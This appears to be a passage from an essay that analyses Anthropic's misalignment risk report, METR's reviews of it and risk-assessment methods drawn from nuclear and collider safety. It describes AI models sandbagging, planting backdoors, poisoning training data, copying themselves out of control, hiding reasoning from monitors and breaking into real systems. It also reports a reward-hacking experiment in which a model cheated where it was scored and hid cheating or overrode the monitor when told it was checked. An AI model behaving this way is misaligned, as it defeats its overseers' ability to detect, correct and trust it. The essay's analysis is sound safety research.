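*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, groups the report's eight pathways into pairs. A model could interfere with safety research, either by sandbagging (deliberately working below its ability) broadly or by undermining particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running without permission inside the company. It could also do damage outside the company by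 undermining research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. The pilot report had a ninth pathway, in which the model harms its developer by leaking information.

All of these require intent. Zvi thinks the list should also cover a model that pursues its own ends and does serious damage in the process. His example is the series of failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack. He considers most of the harm incidental, including the harm to OpenAI's own training process. A company that looked only for deliberate saboteurs could miss a model like that.

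### Three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic calls misalignment severe if it could contribute to harm through one of the eight pathways. It classes such misalignment as known if it already has reason to think the misalignment exists, and as unknown otherwise. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment would appear over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions so narrow that training and testing might both miss it.

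This gives three terms to add together:

total risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each term is then the product described earlier, of probability, harm and the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic gives levels in words for most of these factors, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* collects:

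| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The probability of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has already seen examples, so the company has to argue that these examples do little harm. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on the probability being low, because Anthropic does not assign a level to the harm a pervasively misaligned model would do and has only modest confidence that it could limit that harm.

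The equation covers only misalignment that arises by accident and acts through a listed pathway. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough. Claim 8 is that misalignment somebody engineered on purpose poses little risk.

### Claim 1 and hidden abilities

Most of the factors in the table depend on Claim 1, although none of them comes from it. Anthropic states the claim as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and limit its models. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out something harmful without leaving signs that staff or monitoring systems would detect.

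As Zvi summarises the evidence, the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing the reasoning down, keep something out of their chain of thought (the working that a model writes before it answers), disguise their actions, and misbehave only at selected moments. Zvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Anthropic partly concedes this by listing the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its argument.

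One way to avoid this circularity is to show that a model could not easily fake incompetence, or would have no reason to. Anthropic made both arguments in the pilot report. It had trained Opus 4 heavily for reliable performance, which should have made sandbagging difficult. Pretending to be weak would also work against a scheming model, because the company would give an unreliable model less access and fewer chances to do damage.

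METR doubted both. If the training concentrated on short tasks, it wouldn't have made sandbagging on long ones much harder. A model might also gain by looking weak and waiting for a better opportunity, because researchers would underestimate how fast models were improving. METR called these minor issues for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited anyway. They matter more for a stronger model, because the company can no longer argue that the risk is low because the model is generally incompetent.

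### The claims that build on it

Claim 2, that known misalignment does little expected harm, is mostly a judgement about motive. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour it has seen comes from models trying too hard to do well at their tasks, and it has found no sign of a hidden agenda. The second half of that argument depends on Claim 1, since a model with strong covert capabilities could hide an agenda. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes the report's caveats that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5. Zvi accepts Claim 2 for catastrophic harm only, but thinks Anthropic trusts its reading of the models' motives too much.

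Claim 3 has four supporting arguments:

- Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier, similar models.
- Researchers have produced it by training models to be misaligned, but the results were not subtle, and ordinary training seems unlikely to go as far.
- The particular training used for Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably didn't produce it.
- The alignment assessment would probably have revealed it.

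Anthropic says that the first and last of these make pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and the middle two only "somewhat unlikely". It reaches "very unlikely" only by combining all four. This is reasonable if the arguments are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds by a factor of 5 would together cut them by a factor of 625. But Anthropic's clean experience with earlier models and its clean alignment assessment are not independent, because both count for much less if Claim 1 is wrong and models can hide misalignment.

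The second argument has also lost some force. Anthropic says it is less confident in it since the Hugging Face incident, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls it weak but accepts the four arguments together. Zvi agrees with Claim 3, assuming Model 2 resembles other Claude models, mainly because he thinks people would probably have noticed a pervasive problem. He is more worried that developers know what the alignment assessment measures and may unintentionally train models to do well on it. He notes that Claude raised the same concern in its review of the risk assessment, which is included in the August report.

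In Claim 4, Anthropic makes a similar case about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence, because behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. This is the old argument from incompetence, which weakens with each new model.

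Zvi finds the evidence for Claim 4 thin and doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is very reassuring. A model might behave well until it has enough power to gain a lot from behaving badly. Its misalignment would count as context-dependent even though it would appear in the context that matters.

One experiment in the report shows how strongly context can matter. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Zvi's account, the model then cheated more often wherever it could find a grader or a score, but still looked well aligned where there was nothing to score. When researchers described one coding test to it as a test for reward hacking, it cheated significantly less, and often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for good behaviour. When they told it that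 they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor.

This result supports Anthropic in one respect, since the bad training did not make the model broadly misaligned, but it also shows that a model can adjust its misbehaviour to what it believes about the test. This adjustment was visible in the model's written reasoning, as we would expect for current models if Claim 1 is true. A future model might do the same without writing anything down.

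### Catching at least one attempt

Claim 5 concerns safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic uses automated systems to check much of its staff's use of the models, and people review the cases that look most worrying. For harm that the company can still reverse, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some of them would happen where monitoring could detect them, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that the company could then probably prevent the catastrophe.

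This argument depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 30% chance of catching any single attempt. If ten attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if the model can tell where monitoring is weak and acts only there, the chance of catching each attempt might be only 1%. The chance of catching at least one in ten would then be about 10%, so Claim 5 also depends on Claim 1.

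Zvi also objects that developers already detect and tolerate many small acts of misalignment, so a dangerous one may not stand out. He also thinks a model could do poor safety research from something like a lack of motivation, with no deliberate plan for monitors to find. He doubts that this does serious damage yet.

Some harm can't be reversed. If a model copied itself to computers outside the company's control, catching it afterwards might be too late. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and limit this too, but Zvi says he sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. Anthropic also argues that the risk is lower when outside customers use the model than when the company uses it internally.

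Claim 6, the most cautious of the eight, is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Zvi disagrees even with this, because he thinks that if a model were misaligned across a broad range of inputs and nobody had noticed, Anthropic would have badly misunderstood its own models, and the safeguards it designed based on that understanding would probably fail too.

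Claims 2 to 6 therefore depend on Claim 1 to some degree. According to Zvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. Claims 7 and 8 depend on Claim 1 less directly. For Claim 8, Anthropic says it would be hard for anyone to plant dangerous misalignment undetected, and few people would have a motive. For Claim 7, it says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and the pathways it lists are the ones it could find. Zvi replies that having answers to eight listed problems is weak evidence that Anthropic is ready for an unlisted one, because it designed its safeguards with those eight in mind.

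### Putting numbers into the argument

Anthropic gives no numbers for these terms, so those below are invented. "Harm" here means the chance that the model contributes to one catastrophe if the safeguards prevent nothing.

- Known misalignment: 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001
- Pervasive misalignment: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005
- Context-dependent misalignment: 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

The total is 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500. Most of it comes from pervasive misalignment, even though that is the least likely of the three, because it would do the most harm and the safeguards would stop only half of it.

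The 0.001 for pervasive misalignment could have come from Bayes' rule. Suppose evaluators start at 2% and think a pervasively misaligned model would have only a 5% chance of going undetected through every test and months of use. A clean record then lowers their estimate to about 0.1%. If Claim 1 is false, such a model could go undetected nearly every time, so the clean record is almost no evidence against misalignment and the estimate returns to about 2%, twenty times higher.

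The pervasive term then becomes 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001. The other two terms stay the same, so the total rises to 0.00103, or about 1 in 970, almost thirteen times what it was.

Even this estimate is too low, because a model that can hide from tests can probably hide from monitoring. If the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent also rises, from 10% to 50% for known and context-dependent misalignment and from 50% to 100% for pervasive misalignment, the total becomes 0.00215, about 27 times the original. Reviewers of such a report should spend much more time on Claim 1 than on, say, the exact harm from known misalignment, because doubling that harm would raise the original total by only an eighth.

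### Why Anthropic chose "low"

Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" risk, but it had become less certain and chose a higher rating to allow for the chance that its reasoning was wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes this statement and the company's explanation, which cites "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

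Models had broken into real systems and Anthropic had taken months to find out, which is new evidence about how much it can miss. The Next Web therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. Although hacking is not one of the eight pathways, this evidence bears directly on Claim 5 and on any argument that relies on a clean record.

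Zvi agrees that uncertainty alone would justify "low" rather than "very low", even for someone who accepted every claim. He also objects that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". This risk is added to the others, so no safeguard or small probability elsewhere in the argument can reduce it. If "low" means the same thing for Claim 8 as for the total risk, the total can't be "very low". Zvi would be inclined to say "medium", though he admits that nobody has strictly defined these words.

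He also points out that the August report changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". The change is in the fourth part of the report, outside the misalignment argument, so it probably concerns chemical and biological weapons. It is still a reason for caution about the February ratings.

Reading the report made Zvi slightly less confident that the risk was low. He had expected better arguments from a company with Anthropic's access to the facts. If strong arguments would have reassured him, weaker ones should worry him a little. He still welcomed the report because it disclosed many mistakes that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

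Anthropic published a longer investigation in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It explains that the company first searched the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

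In all four cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The wider search is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undiscovered. It is weaker evidence about sabotage that needs no internet connection, and it relies on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published two reports the following month that rated the risk "very low", and neither report could have taken the incident into account.

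Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents has also changed. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin and, according to Zvi's summary, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better but defended its overall safety record.

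### Misalignment that spreads during use

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to stay safe when a model might be misaligned, has argued that risk reports should consider misalignment that spreads during deployment. Developers rely on tests done before release to describe a model, but copies of the model can influence each other once deployed. One agent might leave a note in a shared file or instruct other agents, and so pass on an aim that none of them had during testing.

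How far a fault spreads then depends on how many other agents each affected agent influences. Suppose a fault appears in a single agent, and every affected agent passes it on to two more. In the 17th round, the fault reaches more than 130,000 new agents. If each affected agent instead passes it on to half an agent on average, the fault dies out after reaching about two agents in total, including the first. A test of single agents can't distinguish between these cases, because it measures how often the fault starts but doesn't measure how readily it spreads.

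Misalignment that spreads this way can move from one of Anthropic's categories to another. It would be context-dependent at first, and rare enough for tests to miss, but could then become pervasive without further training. The arguments for Claim 3 would offer little assurance against this, since they concern what training produced and what the alignment assessment found.

Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview includes a section on what limits the spread of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment. Its August report lists four limitations: stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, more evaluation awareness than expected, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find or more harmful than expected. Spread between agents could make the last of these worse, though the report doesn't list it separately. But spread would also give monitors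 more chances to catch a problem, because agents usually have to leave messages to influence each other. The objection is therefore most serious where agents share files or memory that nobody checks.

### What METR concluded

Anthropic gave METR good access for its review of the pilot report, including an unredacted draft, a critical review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from the alignment assessment, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument relied on, but could not publish the answers. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified.

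METR agreed with the overall rating. It disagreed mainly with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. Complex sabotage might require written planning, but a simple thought such as "this is probably a test" might not. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without it being obvious in the evaluations. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still considered it unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

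The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues, and METR had added a few new ones to its list.

METR was more critical of the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said that several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was especially doubtful about the alignment assessment, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some mild misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. According to its full review (2026), METR had its own evidence to draw on, including preliminary results from unreleased evaluations.

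METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. Some of its confidence therefore came from events after the report rather than from Anthropic's argument. This is a sensible use of evidence, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have such evidence yet. METR also didn't know about the January break-in, which happened in an evaluation rather than in public use. Knowing about it might have led METR to put less weight on the absence of known incidents.

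A reviewer can also refuse to endorse an argument. In a separate section of its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of AI automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR had much less material for its review of the August misalignment argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers said that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. Zvi wrote in a heading that METR questioned the report's methodology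 but affirmed that the risk was low.

Even if Anthropic never uses its veto over what METR publishes, readers can't be sure that a harsher review would have reached them. METR also had less access than it did for the pilot, so its agreement is weaker evidence. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive private data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.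 According to Zvi, that threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic had thought its models were not quite there.

### Other developers

Anthropic's reports are hard to compare with what its competitors publish because the companies don't all answer the same question. In September 2026, OpenAI published a post about safety cases for training. Such a safety case has to cover a period when the model is still changing, so the developer can't rely on tests of the finished model or on months of use without incident.

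METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked all four companies the same question about rogue deployments between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. An assessment like this can show whether one company's safeguards are weaker than another's, which a company can't establish by reviewing itself. But METR's assessment covered only one month, before Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos Preview.

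## When the argument itself may be wrong

Outside reviewers can agree with a risk report and still miss a mistake in it. Anthropic allowed for mistakes in its reasoning when it chose "low" over "very low", but it didn't say how much difference they could make. Researchers who study other rare disasters have tried to calculate that.

### Adding the risk from a flawed argument

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore split the probability into two parts:

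probability of disaster = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

The second part is the allowance for argument error, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself mistaken. Suppose the evaluators of the invented coding assistant calculate that the probability of catastrophe is one in a million. They think there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is then:

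(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the probability they calculated. Almost all of it comes from the second part, so a better calculation that gave 1 in a billion would hardly change the total.

The allowance matters much less for larger risks. If the evaluators had calculated 10%, the same allowance would have changed it to 9.9%. Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher.

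### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimated the chance of a flaw from how often scientists make mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

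They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably more careful, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.
- **Model.** In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
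- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it.

Given these examples, 1% looks like a modest estimate of the chance that a long argument about AI contains a flaw. But most wrong doses do not kill the patient, and most errors in a risk report would not reverse its conclusion. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how often an error would change the conclusion, as well as how often errors occur.

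### The particle colliders

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before a collider called RHIC opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

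That analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the analysis. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion still held.

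Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. Physicists gave three arguments against this, so that if one failed the next would still apply. First, any black holes should evaporate immediately. Second, if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. Third, if they did lose it, they would either grow too slowly to matter, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of the physics, so a number that small can only be the risk assuming the physics is right.

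Ord and colleagues praised the three-part argument but did not think it settled the matter. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

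### Where the risk given a flaw comes from

Nobody had justified a higher figure either. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how large the risk is if the argument is flawed, yet the total depends heavily on that number. If the assistant's evaluators put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, their total falls from about 1 in 10,000 to 1.09 in a million, and the possibility of a flawed argument barely affects the estimate.

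The same step can inflate any small probability. Any argument that dropping a pencil is safe might contain a flaw, so under the formula, dropping one seems too risky. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but doesn't help with AI, because people have described ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe.

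*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, someone could forbid almost anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI in general, but an evaluator who argues that the risk from one particular model is tiny can't use this reply.

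A defensible figure for the risk given a flaw would start with a particular flaw. In the invented calculation for Anthropic's report, the total risk was 0.00008 if models lacked strong covert capabilities and 0.00215 if they had them and could also evade the safeguards. Evaluators who thought there was a 10% chance of the second case would get:

(0.00008 × 0.9) + (0.00215 × 0.1) = 0.000287

This is about 1 in 3,500. Someone who disagrees can say which number they would change and why.

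For flaws that nobody has thought of, the best evaluators can do is ask what they would believe if they had never seen the argument. They would still have other evidence, such as the record of similar models and any safeguards that work whether or not the argument is right. They could also check how often flaws in earlier risk reports changed the conclusion. A default of 1% isn't based on such evidence. If a developer has already raised its rating to allow for mistakes, readers who add their own allowance may count the same doubt twice.

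Doubting the formula doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, and applying the formula raises the estimate to one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that even someone who is 90% sure that using the formula is a mistake should put the risk at about one in 10 million.

### Steps that fail together or go missing

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also introduce errors. The assistant's evaluators assumed a 1 in 10 chance that monitoring would fail to stop a model skilled enough to carry out sabotage. If they got that figure by testing the monitoring on ordinary models, it may be too low, because a model with the skill for sabotage may also be good at evading monitors. The right figure might be 1 in 2, which would raise the probability of catastrophe from one in a million to five in a million.

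Engineers met the same problem in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combine their probabilities. For one reactor type, they needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. The chance that all three fail is one in a trillion if the rods fail independently, but one in a million if 1 in 100 single failures also causes the other two to fail.

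The analysts didn't know which of the two numbers was closer to the truth, so they took the geometric mean (the square root of their product) and got one in a billion. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. The commission's staff instead started from a German reactor whose entire shutdown system turned out not to work during a test. They estimated that the chance of such a system failing when needed was four to five times the study's figure.

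Analysts can also overlook a route to disaster, which makes their risk estimate too low, or an obstacle to one, which makes it too high. The Reactor Safety Study probably did both. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. But the study also didn't account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. No list of accident sequences can be complete, so Lewis and colleagues asked analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the sequences they omitted added little risk. Anthropic's list of eight pathways needs the same kind of support.

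A third error arises if people avoid extreme probabilities. If a disaster requires six steps and each has a true probability of 95%, the disaster is 74% likely, but an evaluator who says 80% for each step gets 26%. When the steps are unlikely, the estimate comes out too high instead. If three steps each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator says 1 in 100 for each, the product is a thousand times too high. The more steps a risk is broken into, the more this habit can distort the answer.

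### Why the average can be far above the typical value

The two estimates for the control rods differ so much because the possible values are so far apart. When uncertainty spans several factors of ten, the mean can be far above the median, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and evaluators think each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. There are eight equally likely combinations. In seven of them, at least one step has a probability of 1%, so the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. In the eighth, all three are 99% and the risk is 97%, which raises the mean over all eight to 12.5%.

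In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied this idea to the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with roughly human-level general abilities, would escape control and cause a catastrophe if somebody built it. This risk is much broader than the risk from one deployed model. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six steps. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Treating each probability as a spread of possible values gave a best estimate of 1.6% and a better than even chance that the risk was below 3%.

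When asked for the overall probability directly, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, somewhat more than the 18.7% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Their average for every step was above 50%, so the gap could be explained by respondents avoiding extreme numbers, but the survey can't show that they did.

Bates concludes that "means are misleading", which is true for someone who wants to know what the risk most probably is, but the mean is the right number for expected harm. Someone who can't tell which of the eight combinations is real faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, however low the risk is in most of them. If the steps vary independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so spreading out each step's values around the same mean lowers the median of the products but doesn't change their mean.

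Bates's more useful conclusion is that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In the three-step example, the answer would move the evaluators' estimate from 12.5% to either 97% or less than 1%. Bates also warns that the results hold only under quite specific assumptions about how the risk is structured. Some of the survey's questions were ambiguous, and treating disagreement between people as a range of possible risks is a choice about how to combine forecasts.

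There is a formula for one common case. If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If evaluators are 90% sure that their median is right to within a factor of 5, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If they are 90% sure only to within a factor of 20, it is about 5 times the median. An evaluator who is too confident therefore also underestimates the mean, even if the median is exactly right.

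### What happened to the nuclear estimates

The Reactor Safety Study gave its estimates as medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers had mistaken them for means. One estimate, according to *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems*, was a 1 in 200,000 chance per reactor per year that the core would melt and release radioactivity into the atmosphere.

Lewis and colleagues supported the study's method and thought expert judgement could be a reasonable substitute for missing data, much as the final odds in horse racing match the results quite well over time. But they concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The analysts had little data on many parts, had handled failures with a common cause badly, and had extended results from detailed examinations of two reactors to 98 others. The study gave its final probability a margin of error of a factor of 5 either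 way. Lewis and colleagues were sure this was too small, but they couldn't say what the factor should be, or even whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low.

The electricity industry's research institute disagreed about the last point. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimates were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, a paper named after the study's report number, widened the factor of 5 for the probability of early deaths to 20, but thought the median might be too high. So flaws in a risk estimate do not always mean that the risk is higher, because the analysts may have made cautious assumptions that more than cancel their mistakes.

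The accident record has since provided a rough check. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five accidents with core damage in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima in Japan are treated as one event or three. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the paper calls the most conservative estimate, there should have been about one such accident.

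Three accidents are weaker evidence against that estimate than they seem. If the expected number is between 1 and 1.5, there is an 8% to 19% chance of three or more. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately gives five accidents, which would be much more surprising if they were independent, but a single tsunami struck all three reactors. Chernobyl also had a different and less stable design from the reactors the estimate describes. The record is much harder to reconcile with lower estimates. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 2,000.

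Experts still disagree about what the record of nuclear accidents shows. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the record rules out the industry's risk analyses with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between regions and over time. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission after one of its commissioners became concerned that comparisons of the record with such analyses were oversimplified. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) recommends using both the record and risk assessment, because risk assessment has defects when analysts use it to quantify overall risk. Wheatley and colleagues also counted precursors, smaller events that could have led to core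 damage, to get more data than a handful of disasters could provide.

The Reactor Safety Study was more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their total. It found that small coolant leaks and human error were important sources of risk, but Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The following year, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

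### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply these methods to AI. Assessors examine a model's abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a software tool combines the results into a report card.

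When data are scarce, probability ranges reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but the uncertainty still grows when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of five steps has a range whose top is ten times its bottom, the highest possible product is 100,000 times the lowest.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to assess than a reactor. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power plant into pumps and valves. An AI system may also discover new ways to fail. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and they accept that no current method can guarantee safety.

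Their framework is meant to produce absolute estimates of risk. Lewis and colleagues advised the nuclear regulator to avoid these unless it had enough data and could quantify the uncertainty, and AI evaluators seldom meet either condition. For now, the framework is probably more useful for finding neglected routes to harm and showing which assumptions matter most.

### How confident a safety case can be

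*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. It examines one small part of a case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven components, including the quality of the evidence. If the components are independent and all seven must hold, the confidence in the claim is the product of their probabilities. For 95% confidence, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

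With more modest illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90% for each component, confidence in the claim fell to 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to 150%, so this method gave no confidence in the claim.

Barrett and colleagues describe several limits of these calculations. The components are not really independent, since the same team and budget may support several of them. Every extra uncertain claim also lowers the total, even if the developer added it to make the argument more careful. Analysts can adjust the result by hand, but this makes it partly subjective. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, as they did for the black holes, provided they rely on different assumptions.

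Barrett and colleagues suggest asking several language models to act as a panel of experts, which would make the starting probabilities easier for outsiders to reproduce. But the models may share blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

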